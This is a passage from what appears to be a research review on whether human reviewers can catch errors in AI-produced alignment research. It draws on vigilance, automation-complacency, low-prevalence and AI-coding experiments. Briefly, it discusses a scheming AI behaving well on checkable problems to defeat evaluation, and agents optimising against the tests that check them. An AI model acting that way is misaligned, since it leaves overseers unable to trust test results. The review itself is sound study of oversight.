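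Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is, all ten studies give reassuring results whatever the model is like. The probability of scheming is then

(0.1 + 0.9/1,024) / (1 + 0.1 + 0.9/1,024) ≈ 9.2%.

This is about 90 times the first figure. More papers of the same kind barely help, because the probability can't fall below 9.1% however many the agents produce. We would learn more from a single study that tested the shared theory than from another thousand that assumed it.

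In practice, nobody identifies the 10% for the reviewer, and she may not know that the papers share an assumption. According to the paper, groups of results can depend on each other even when no two of them do, so comparing papers in pairs would not reveal every connection. She could ask an agent to pick the few papers that matter most, but then she would have to trust its choice.

This step needs the least evidence of any in the argument because it follows from the rules of probability. The claim that AI research is more correlated than human research is still conjecture. Human scientists also share theories, methods and biases, but the paper argues that AI agents share weights, training processes and data as well, which adds correlation that human research doesn't have. That is a good reason to expect a difference, but the paper doesn't measure it.

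### How much depends on inattention

A fully attentive reviewer would not skim when the workload is heavy, or approve a paper merely because it passed the AI's check. If the raters who trained the agent had only five minutes for each answer, the surviving errors are those that people miss in five minutes, and she might find many of them in an afternoon. But she would miss the surviving errors too if the raters were as careful as she is.

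Closer attention would help a reviewer much less with an unstated assumption or an argument she can't follow. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris and colleagues describe how human judgement enters at every stage of making an AI system, from choosing its training data to supervising it at work. They name five weaknesses in this supervision: limited attention, limited expertise, biased judgement that varies with context, disagreement over values, and limited reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. Only the first would clearly go away if reviewers had unlimited time. They say the psychology of these judgements is "strikingly under-examined", so we can't say which weakness lets the most errors through.

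Researchers could measure what careful people miss by using tasks with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts work that experts can grade, or asking one team to hide errors in a body of research while another looks for them. But planted errors may differ from errors that survived training because raters kept missing them, so a reviewer's catch rate on planted errors could overstate how many of the surviving ones they would catch.

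### Why passing the tests is not enough

In *Automation collapse* (2024), Irving, Korbak and Hilton argue that people still have to do the work of understanding even if they try to be safer by ignoring the AI's arguments and looking only at whether its methods work.

They compare three ways to develop a method for producing safe AI. People can design the method and leave the details to AI, the AI can design it while people check only how the resulting models perform in tests, or the AI can design it while people check both the test results and the AI's reasoning. A developer who relies on tests alone needs some reason to believe that an unsafe model would have failed them. Somebody must either understand afterwards what the AI did or explain in advance why the whole arrangement of agent, experiments and tests is trustworthy. An explanation in advance amounts to a safety method that people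 designed, with AI filling in the details, which is the collapse the title refers to.

Suppose an agent tries 1,000 training methods, of which ten produce honest models. The test passes all ten, but it also wrongly passes 1% of the rest, or about ten more, so only about half of the methods that pass are good. If people had proposed the methods and half of the methods were good, about 99% of those that passed would be good. The test is identical in both cases, so a reviewer can't tell how reliable a pass is without knowing how the agent found the method.

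The agent's search may be worse than random, because the agent can learn what the test rewards. According to the post, even if developers limit how hard the agent optimises, they still have to understand why the limit is strict enough to keep the test reliable.

The post makes an argument about what counts as evidence and reports no experiment. I doubt an experiment would overturn its central point, but the argument leaves open how much understanding is enough. Regulators approve drugs whose mechanism nobody fully knows because they understand why a randomised trial works. A developer might likewise trust a test without understanding everything the agent did, as long as somebody understood the test and the search.

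One commenter on *Automation collapse* asks why reading the AI's reasoning doesn't collapse in the same way. A reviewer who finds an argument convincing needs reason to think that arguments that convince her are usually right. Her years of experience with human colleagues' arguments may be a poor guide to arguments from an AI system trained to be convincing. She can confirm a flaw once somebody points it out, but when she and the AI reviewer both find nothing wrong, she has no comparable way to confirm that they haven't missed one.

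### The case that people can evaluate AI research

Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He asks whether people can evaluate AI-produced research that is at the level of top human experts, which is easier than evaluating the work of a superintelligence, and he initially sets aside the possibility that the AI is scheming.

He distinguishes between judging an output and judging the process that produced it. A reader can judge a string theory textbook by following the physics, or by considering the authors' reputation and the peer review behind it. People usually do some of both. A detective believes a suspect's detailed, consistent alibi partly because most people would struggle to invent one. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence.

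Ordinary review may work less well on AI output. A scientist who reviews a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get the right answer, so she mainly has to look for honest mistakes. Carlsmith accepts that it may be harder to get evidence that an AI system was trying to get the right answer, and that reviewers would then have to be better at judging the output itself.

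He also thinks that researchers can gather evidence about the process. They could train an AI on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones that people can still check, and use the results to predict its performance on problems that nobody can check. He says that a scheming AI could defeat this method by behaving well on the checkable problems. Bowkis and colleagues object that even without scheming, nobody can directly measure success on a task they can't evaluate. Both points seem right to me. The experiment would provide evidence, but applying its results to problems that nobody can check would still be an extrapolation.

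Carlsmith bases his optimism mainly on a comparison with other sciences. In some research, people only have to check whether a number improved, such as a model's error in predicting text. In what he calls normal science, including biology and physics, people have to interpret results, but experiments and mathematics constrain their interpretations, and they have a good record of reaching agreement. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or speculation about the future, people can do little except think and argue, and they often keep disagreeing. He places much of alignment research in normal science. It even has an advantage over biology, because researchers can look inside an AI model and run experiments at computer speed.

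He adds that companies need to evaluate AI work in every field they want to automate, so they will spend heavily on better methods. But a mistake about safety may leave no chance to try again, unlike mistakes elsewhere, which may result only in a failed training run.

Bowkis and colleagues interpret the history of science differently. They think scientists often judged badly at the time and later experiments corrected them, and that correction has worked less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. If they are right, the good record of physics is evidence for repeated testing more than for any one reviewer's judgement. That record also comes from research by humans, whose errors had not been shaped by training on human approval.

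The implications of the two views depend on when somebody relies on the result. If a group can cheaply repeat a study before building on it, a reviewer who approves a wrong paper only delays the correction. But if a company deploys a model based on a safety assessment, the correction may come too late, so the reviewer has to catch any errors before deployment.

Carlsmith agrees that such an assessment is partly conceptual, since someone must combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that building the first expert-level AI researchers won't require major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. If it does, and people need a lot of AI help to make those advances, the help would have to come from systems below that level, on the kind of work that people are worst at checking.

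## Laboratory experiments on people monitoring reliable machines

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows where every error is, so she can measure exactly what fraction a person catches. Psychologists have done this since the 1940s with simulated radar displays, aircraft gauges and luggage X-rays. People in these experiments often miss things they can easily detect under other conditions, so experimenters can find out which conditions matter.

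### Two hours at the clock

The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study why people on watch miss signals. He built a simplified radar display, known as the Clock Test, in which a pointer moved round a blank dial in regular steps and occasionally took a double step, which the participant had to report. In his 1948 results, detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. A telephone call during the watch improved performance again, so the participants were still able to see the signals.

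Researchers still disagree about why detection falls, but false alarms help distinguish the explanations. Suppose the earlier reviewer starts by flagging 80% of seeded errors and 10% of sound results, and an hour later flags only 40% of the errors. If she has only become more reluctant to object, she should now flag about 0.9% of the sound results. If she has stopped paying attention half the time, and flags nothing during those lapses, she should flag 5%.

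If she is inattentive, her d′ falls from 2.1 to 1.4, which looks like a loss of ability even though she is as good as ever when she is paying attention. Telling inattention from reluctance takes many sound results. In 1,000 of them, she would raise about nine false alarms if she were reluctant and 50 if she were inattentive, but in a batch of 20 she would probably raise none or one either way.

### A machine that fails at a steady rate

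Unlike Mackworth's participants, the 24 adults in Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues' *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992) had a machine to rely on. In a flight simulation, they controlled steering and fuel manually while an automated system monitored the gauges. When the system detected a fault, a red light came on and the system corrected the fault within four seconds. Bagheri and Jamieson later used the same kind of simulation for their sampling model.

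When the system missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to spot the fault on the gauge and press a key. If the participant missed it too, the fault cleared itself after ten seconds and left little trace on the screen. The green light was much like a pass report on research containing an error that the AI verifier missed.

For some participants, the system caught the same number of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block, 14 for half of them and nine for the other half. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and nine from one block to the next. The experimenters told all participants that the system was not completely reliable and that they had to catch the faults it missed, but also that they should focus on steering and fuel.

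Participants with the variable system were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while the detection rate of those with the constant system stayed low. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in each of the 11 blocks that followed. In the last two blocks, the experimenters switched the automation off to simulate a total breakdown. The constant group improved but did not reach the variable group's level.

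Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, a mindset that forms when a person first encounters a device and strengthens as the device keeps behaving the same way. Someone whose machine's performance varies over time has less chance to form a fixed view of it.

The result fits poorly with the theory that people just match their checking to the error rate. Participants in both groups had an average of 4.5 faults per block to catch themselves, so a higher failure rate can't explain why the variable group did better. Within the constant group, people whose system missed seven faults per block did not detect a significantly larger share than people whose system missed two. If the theory were right, they might have, provided that looking at the gauges more often raises the detection rate when more faults are getting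 through. But the experiment divided 24 people among four conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 participants, apparently including those 24. The gap in fault detection between constant and variable reliability was large after about 20 minutes. There was no gap when watching the gauges was the participants' only task, and they detected the faults very efficiently under both conditions.

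So the participants could recognise faults, but they missed them when they had other work to do while monitoring a reliable machine. The machine's reliability alone was not enough to cause this. This matters for research review because the person approving a result usually has her own studies to run. A reviewer with no other duties would be more like the participants who did well, provided her queue was short enough for her to read everything in it.

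People who monitor a machine less may be making good use of the time on other tasks. In another experiment in the 1992 report, a computer took over one of three flight tasks completely, and people performed better on some of the tasks they still did by hand. The benefit faded with practice. The experimenters also added small irregularities to the computer's work and asked people afterwards which they had noticed. People reported half of them when the computer was steering, 40% when it was watching the gauges and 25% when it was managing fuel, the most complicated task.

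The constant group never caught up, even after 100 minutes of practice at supervising the automation. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the wider literature in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Expertise does not prevent it either, since an expert may be better at recognising a fault but still has to look at the gauge to notice it.

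These machines were far less reliable than a good verifier. Even the more reliable one left the participant a fault to catch every five minutes on average, while a reviewer whose verifier lets through two errors in 1,000 results may go days without an error to catch. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could also hamper people's response when a system that had been 99% or 100% reliable fails completely, but they did not test such a system.

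A long run of successes might also have its own effect. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied people's first encounter with a failure after repeated use of automation that worked, and distinguished incorrect advice from missing advice. In May 2026, researchers proposed a more direct test for current AI systems. They plan to have 200 people look for phishing messages with an AI's help and to measure how streaks of correct answers affect their checking. They predict that long streaks will make people worse at catching the AI's eventual mistake, but the study is so far only a design and has no data.

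### Advice that the instruments contradict

The gauge experiments mostly concern people who failed to look. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied what happens when a machine also recommends an action. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999, 80 students performed a simulated flight task. All of them could see instruments that were always accurate, and some also had an aid that announced most events and recommended responses.

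Participants with the aid missed about 41% of the events that it failed to announce (errors of omission), while participants without it missed about 3% of the same events. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, participants followed it about 65% of the time (errors of commission). Students with the same training but no aid could read the instruments correctly, so the aid's users already had the information they needed and relied on the aid too much.

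In related simulator work, professional pilots shut down an engine after a false automated fire warning, even though the other engine instruments looked normal. Acting on a fire warning is less obviously a mistake than ignoring a faulty gauge, because a pilot who waits to confirm a real fire may lose the aircraft. A reviewer with a favourable AI report does not have that excuse, because delaying an approval by an hour rarely does much harm.

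In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey are more pessimistic about automation bias than about complacency. They conclude that training and instructions do not prevent the bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. Mosier and Skitka's later experiments on accountability and two-person crews are relevant to that conclusion.

The 65% figure for the students doesn't separate those who never looked at the instruments from those who saw the conflict and deferred to the aid. Making the instruments harder to ignore could help only those who never looked.

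### Physicians and a failing AI

In a more recent randomised study, published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%, so every answer it gave in the last block was wrong. The figures here come from Neely's summary of the study in *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026).

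The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. If they had accepted every answer, they would have scored about 90% at the start and zero at the end. They were therefore using some judgment of their own, but not enough to override the AI reliably when it was wrong.

How much the AI misled the physicians depends on how well they would have classified the sounds without it. If they would have scored 58% on the last block unaided, the AI's advice, which was always wrong, did not lower their average score. If they would have scored 80%, it lowered their average by 22 points. The last block also differed from the others because the researchers deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues, which may have made the cases harder to judge with or without advice.

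Most of the physicians also failed to notice that the system had deteriorated. Six of them (12.5%) volunteered that it had got worse, and 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked directly. A physician can reject several wrong answers, each on its own merits, without concluding that the system is broken. In the final check on research, failing to notice the deterioration may be more serious than accepting a single wrong answer. Rejecting one bad paper protects one result, but if a reviewer realises that the verifier has stopped working, her group can recheck everything it passed that month.

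One group of physicians had to form a view before seeing the AI's answer, a procedure known as cognitive forcing. It did not improve their performance. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, they scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The procedure should have helped in that block, since almost any independent view would have been better than the AI's advice.

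With only 48 physicians, the 13-point difference could be partly chance, so it doesn't establish that forming a view first does harm. But the result weakens the case for having a reviewer record her verdict before she reads the pass report, because she may abandon a correct verdict when the AI disagrees.

Neely also reports that 38% of the participants were still in training and that the AI failed far more abruptly than most real systems do. An abrupt failure ought to be easier to notice than a gradual one, which makes the low detection rate more worrying. He doubts that someone who approves an AI agent's output fifty times a day would do better than physicians who knew they were in an experiment. That is a reasonable guess, though someone who does a task that often may also know it better.

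### When almost nothing is wrong

People can miss errors simply because the errors are rare, even with no machine to defer to. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for tools, a task loosely modelled on luggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found the effect with letters, road hazards, mammograms and images of skin lesions.

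In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff asked whether people fail to see rare targets or see them too late. Twenty young adults each searched 1,400 displays for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. They had no time limit, and the experimenters warned them that tools would usually be rare and not to answer "absent" automatically. Half could press a key to reverse their previous answer after the next display appeared. The table shows the results, with d′ calculated here from the group averages.

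| Displays with a tool | Missed, no corrections | Missed, corrections allowed | False alarms, no corrections | d′, no corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% | 0.70% | 3.7 |
| 10% | 19% | 10% | 0.22% | 3.7 |
| 2% | 31% | 10% | 0.06% | 3.7 |

Among people who couldn't correct their answers, the miss rate tripled while d′ stayed the same. They seem to have become less willing to report a tool but no worse at telling one from a toy. The d′ figures are rough because each depends on a total of only about four to seven false alarms. But *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes the same general pattern in earlier work, in which both hits and false alarms fell as targets became rarer.

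Under signal detection theory, a stricter standard is partly justified when errors are rare. But Fleck and Mitroff told participants that missing a tool was like missing a dangerous item in a bag, so a miss was supposed to matter more than a false alarm.

The correction key let people reduce their misses of rare tools from 27% to 10%, without anyone telling them they were wrong. They had noticed the tool, but only after pressing "absent". Even people without the key slowed down by about 161 milliseconds, on average, after missing a rare tool, as though they knew they had made a mistake. This failure differs from both inattention and deference because the person has the right answer but responds too soon to use it.

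Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity does not affect errors in searches that people can correct, but their data are slightly less clear. The miss rate rose from 4% to 10% when tools became rare, though this increase was not statistically significant in a group of only ten people.

According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners also show the low-prevalence effect, and it has proved hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and others tried, including making people respond more slowly. The only change that raised detection of rare targets was adding short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback. This also raised false alarms, which suggests that it made people more willing to report a target rather than better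 at seeing one.

The eye-movement research also found that when targets are rare, people look directly at fewer objects in each image and answer "absent" sooner. These shorter searches and people's reluctance to report a target can both contribute to the misses. Forcing people to wait longer before answering does not necessarily change where they look.

A particular type of error can also be much rarer than errors in general. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes players searching for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%. Some of the rarest items may have been harder to recognise, so frequency may not explain the whole gap. Still, an organisation that seeds the same three errors every week may only be measuring how well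 its reviewers know those errors.

### From displays to papers

A double step on Mackworth's clock was over in a moment and a faulty gauge recovered after ten seconds, so a participant who was looking elsewhere had no second chance to notice. A flawed paper, by contrast, stays on the reviewer's screen for as long as she wants, and she can take a break and reread it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws this distinction between classic vigilance tasks, where the signals are brief, and medical screening, where an image remains until the expert moves on.

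The ordinary vigilance decrement should therefore matter less in research review than at a radar screen. A reviewer whose attention drifts for a minute while reading loses time but may still catch the error. The larger danger is that she decides to stop too early or never opens the records at all.

Fleck and Mitroff thought the low-prevalence effect might also be absent when people work more slowly. Their participants took less than three seconds per display, whereas radiologists typically spent 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray image and read fewer than 100 a day. They cited a large radiology study from 2003 that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy.

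A later test in a working clinic is less reassuring. The trade report *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes how researchers slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer. The clinic's readers missed 30% of the cancers, and researchers in the field count the study as evidence that rarity affects trained radiologists. These readers had years of training and images that stayed on the screen, so letting reviewers set their own pace is not enough to protect them from the effect.

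Being able to reopen a decision helps only if something prompts the reviewer to do it. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people realized their mistakes from memory within seconds, and the key let them correct only their previous answer. A reviewer who clicks "approve" and then feels uneasy about a null control could benefit from a similar option. If she noticed nothing when she read the paper, she would need an external prompt, such as a failed replication, and by then other people may have built on the result.

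These experiments differ most from reviewing research in how hard it is to recognise an error. Anyone can tell a hammer from a toy duck, and people who watched only the gauges caught nearly every fault they had to catch. Because such errors are easy to recognise, the experiments can show clearly that people who were able to see a problem didn't look for it, or looked and went along with the machine. A reviewer may study the shuffled embeddings in the wetland paper at length and still not know that they undermine its claim. The heart-sound study comes closest to the reviewer's situation, because classifying a heart sound takes expertise that a physician may not have. It is also the study in which an independent first look helped least.

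## Experiments with programmers whose AI-written code has passed its checks

Experiments with programmers resemble the final human check on research more closely than experiments with radar screens and luggage X-rays do. A bug can be much harder to recognise than a faulty gauge, and programmers routinely run tests before they hand code over, so they have a real verifier to rely on.

### A short history of accepted suggestions

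Early AI coding tools such as GitHub Copilot suggested code as the programmer typed. The programmer pressed tab to accept a suggestion or kept typing to ignore it. In early 2022, developers accepted 27% of Copilot's suggestions (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, 2022). ZoomInfo and Accenture later reported similar rates of 33% and about 30% (*The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development*, 2025).

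These rates are weak evidence of how carefully anyone checked. Programmers may have ignored correct suggestions because they wanted something else, and may have later changed or deleted suggestions they accepted. On average, 64% of accepted suggestions were unchanged after 30 seconds, and 46% after ten minutes. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) found that the acceptance rate rose over several months of use, which could mean that people checked less or that they had learned when the tool was useful.

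Researchers can learn more by planting wrong suggestions. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 programming students a tool that occasionally suggested a line at odds with what they were doing, such as one that lowered a counter they needed to raise. Students who pressed tab more often also accepted more of these lines, with a correlation of 0.73. Some of that correlation is expected, since anyone who accepts every suggestion also accepts the wrong ones. Accepting wrong lines had little to do with whether the finished program worked, perhaps because students could fix them later.

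The best-known early experiment, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), gave 47 people, mostly students, five security-related tasks. The 33 with an AI assistant wrote secure code less often than the 14 without one on four of the five tasks, yet on average they rated their answers as more secure on all five. One participant took a solution from the assistant, added a missing import, wrote tests and submitted the code once they showed that it worked, although it was not secure.

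Perry and colleagues' result is weaker than its fame suggests. When they pooled the tasks and adjusted for experience, the difference in security between programmers with and without AI narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). In *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022), 58 students wrote a shopping-list program, and those with AI produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without. The students in the assisted group had written 63% of the bugs in their code themselves.

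Later studies have revised some of the earlier findings. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a replication in which the share of insecure Copilot suggestions fell from about 37% to 27%. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), Mousavi, Islam and colleagues tested 44 professional developers, who each did one task with Copilot and another without. Copilot helped them write code that worked, but did not make the code significantly more secure. Many didn't realise their code was insecure, even though the researchers had told them security would count.

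*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) studied 15 professional engineers who used AI assistants and found that their thinking about security had shifted from when they wrote code to when they reviewed it. Coding agents now edit files and run tests on their own, so programmers may have no individual suggestions to accept or ignore. They see a finished change that has already passed its checks.

### Correct code, silent defects and visible failures

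In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks in a laboratory with an AI agent, which wrote its code directly into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. Their code had to pass a set of hidden checks before they could hand in each task. The researchers told them at the start that the checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that every requirement was met.

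Each participant met three conditions, once in each of two rounds:

| Condition | The agent's code | The checks |
|---|---|---|
| No defect | Correct | Pass |
| Silent defect | Breaks a less obvious requirement or fails in an unusual case | Pass |
| Visible failure | Plainly broken, for example returning an empty result | Fail, with a comment that reveals the problem |

A silent defect is a silent error placed in the work on purpose. Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome. They recognised about four more but failed to fix them, so the catch rate was about 45%.

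People may catch even fewer errors in ordinary work. Half of the code that initially passed the checks was wrong, whereas a good verifier might let through a few errors in a thousand results, and the experiments on visual search found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. On the other hand, nothing important depended on these programs. One participant said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would have done more checking on more serious work, as we would expect of someone who samples sensibly.

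Participants' confidence gave almost no warning that they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.1 for the defects they resolved and 3.5 for those they missed. But these ratings were useful mainly for comparing one person's tasks with each other, because a participant who generally claimed to be thorough had not necessarily checked more than someone who claimed less.

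Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair, which people who missed the defect did not have to make. The tasks that took longest did not have the highest success rates. Participants spent 8.7 minutes on the Conflicts task, where one person in 12 resolved the defect, and 6.1 minutes on Billing, where nine did.

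People who knew more Python resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### A refund that the code ignored

The Billing task shows why a participant could test the code several times and still miss the defect. The agent had to write a function that adds up a gym member's charges, subtracts refunds and leaves out cancelled charges. The defective version treated a refund as a cancellation, so it ignored the refund instead of subtracting it. With invented amounts, three possible tests would give these results:

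| Entries in the test | Correct total | Defective code's total |
|---|---|---|
| $50 approved | $50 | $50 |
| $50 approved, $20 cancelled | $50 | $50 |
| $50 approved, $50 refunded | $0 | $50 |

The first test is generic and confirms only that the function can add up a charge. The second takes more thought because it checks a special case from the task description, but not the one the code gets wrong. Only the third exposes the defect, and the participant still has to notice that a member who got all their money back should owe nothing. Someone could also find the defect just by reading the code closely.

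In Conflicts, the function had to merge overlapping classes held in the same room. The defective version also merged back-to-back classes, so a class from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11 became a single booking. Tests with clearly overlapping classes or classes an hour apart would pass, so the participant had to test back-to-back classes to expose the defect. Many more people resolved the Billing defect, perhaps because the Billing description mentions refunds, while testers had to think of the shared boundary themselves.

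The overall 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Six defects like the one in Conflicts would have produced a figure closer to 8%, and six like the one in Billing would have produced one closer to 75%. Participants' average confidence was similar in the two tasks, at 4.1 and 4.5, so they had little sense of how different their chances were.

### What participants did when they missed a defect

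In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, participants did more than run the required checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got, and their counts can be used to roughly divide the 43 misses among the three failures of not looking, deferring and being unable to tell.

| What the participant did | Misses | Closest failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 | Did not look |
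| Checked in a generic way | 23 | Did not look, or deferred |
| Tested a relevant risk, but the wrong one | 5 | Could not tell where the risk lay |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 | Could not tell, or deferred |
| Recognised the defect but did not resolve it | 4 | None of the three |

The six people who ran only the required checks are the easiest to classify, although they may have stopped there because they trusted the result. The 23 generic checks are harder to classify. Some participants reran the supplied example, and others asked the agent to "check" its own code without saying what to look for, which left the judgment to the system that had made the mistake. The counts don't show how many misses came from each kind of generic check.

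One participant, P29, could fit all three descriptions. P29 ran the tests and said that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct," which sounds like deference. P29 also reported not understanding all of the implementation, and so might not have found the defect by reading the code. Encouraging P29 more strongly to be independent would not have been enough.

P26 noticed that the example supplied for another task didn't test whether the program ignored capital letters, which was one of the requirements. P26 ran that test, and the code failed. The important step was asking what the existing checks had left out. P27 had the agent write the tests and then ran them, which can work only if somebody notices which requirements those tests omit.

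The experiment can't show how many defects participants missed because the checks had passed. That would require a comparable group who reviewed the same defective code without a pass report. The visible failures can't serve as that comparison, because their defects were cruder and a comment revealed the problem. Participants readily found those errors, but they might have noticed an empty result without help.

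Interviews with 12 other people before the experiment, all regular users of AI, suggest that people sometimes choose not to look. Several said they checked less when the stakes were low or time was short. One described examining the AI's work at first, then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another said the problem was a lack of discipline rather than awareness. A third said that when busy, "I might not even realize" that it was happening. These are recollections, and people can't easily report lapses they never noticed.

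Activity logs would not have identified the careful participants either. People spent 62% of the time not typing when they resolved a silent defect and 43% when they missed it, but they may have been reading, thinking or waiting for the agent. Eye movements did not reliably distinguish the two outcomes, and heart rate and breathing did not distinguish them at all.

### When judging correctness is the whole task

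People have less opportunity to skip checking when an experiment asks them directly whether something is correct. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) gave 86 programmers short Python functions and AI-written assertions about them. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a function's output meets a condition and raises an error if it doesn't. The participants were therefore judging a verifier: they could assume that the function was right and had to decide whether the assertion described it correctly.

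Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones. If we treat a rejection as a reported error, d′ is about 0.6, so they were only slightly able to tell correct assertions from incorrect ones. They also leaned towards accepting. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. They took an average of 97 seconds to accept an incorrect assertion and 123 seconds to reject one.

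One function returned the items that two lists had in common, with duplicates removed. The incorrect assertion left them in, so for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it required [1, 1] instead of [1] and would have raised an error. Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion recognised it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion for the same function accepted it.

Kaufman and Murali suggest that people may be inclined to accept what an AI has written, or that finding a logical mistake may be harder than confirming a correct statement. No verifier had passed the assertions, so participants can't have made these errors by deferring to a pass report. They probably made more of them because they couldn't tell whether an assertion was correct, although some may have read hastily.

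The researchers also asked ten people to think aloud while they judged assertions. When they judged an assertion to be wrong, they had usually worked through a specific input that would make it fail. When they relied on intuition, they were wrong in seven of 12 cases. In *Looks Fine to Me*, P26 succeeded in much the same way, by finding a case that the code might not handle.

Neither programming experience nor Python expertise predicted accuracy among the 86 programmers, but Python proficiency was associated with success in *Looks Fine to Me*. Unlike the 86 programmers, Dissanayake and colleagues' participants had to decide what to test and then repair the code, and skilled programmers may be better at those steps. Their study also had very few beginners and advanced programmers, so chance may explain some of the difference.

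GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models, wrote the assertions, and the researchers deliberately chose one correct and one incorrect assertion for each function. The 49% figure therefore measures how well people spot such errors, not how often current AI systems make them. It is still a problem for any plan to have people review AI-written tests instead of AI-written code, because a bad test they approve becomes part of the verifier that everyone relies on afterwards.

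### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their first three solutions had done. They were no more likely to go beyond the required checks then, but they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. One participant, surprised to have failed a task, suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly from then on.

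Practice may account for some of the improvement, because every participant saw the results and there was no comparison group. If the results did help, few reviewers at work would get the same benefit. A person who approves a flawed result may not hear about it for months, if at all, and is unlikely to receive a list of the errors she missed. Participants' average confidence on tasks with silent defects barely fell after they saw the results, from 4.17 to 4.09.

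Overall, participants did not check more carefully after they had seen the agent's code fail, though the researchers had also expected this. Participants resolved 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round and 40% of those that came after it. But half of the "before" tasks were in the second round, after everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first.

The order of the tasks seemed to matter more. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A failure may put people on their guard, and a single success may make them relax again. This fits with some participants' comments that they treated the agent's later work with suspicion. If so, it would matter a great deal for research review, where long runs of successes are normal.

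The comparison is too small to be strong evidence, and its 11 tasks came from only six people. If they had resolved two defects instead of one, the p-value from Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, would have been about 0.14, far from statistical significance. The published counts also disagree by one. The two groups' successes, 12 and one, add up to 13, but the overall rate of 40% implies 14. Success rates of 13 of 24 and 1 of 11 would produce the reported p-value of 0.023, so the missing success probably belongs to the larger group.

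The two groups also had only two tasks in common, Equipment and Waitlist. Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each task and the gap remained significant, but with so few people the adjustment can't remove much doubt. They describe the result as suggestive.

If alertness had merely worn off after the correct task, the six people should have returned to roughly the 39% that participants resolved before a visible failure, but they resolved only 9%. Either a success after a failure makes people less careful than they were to begin with, or these six did unusually badly for some other reason. To find out, researchers would need to vary the number of correct tasks between the failure and the silent defect, and test many more people at each interval.

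## Experiments in which an AI helps people judge AI output

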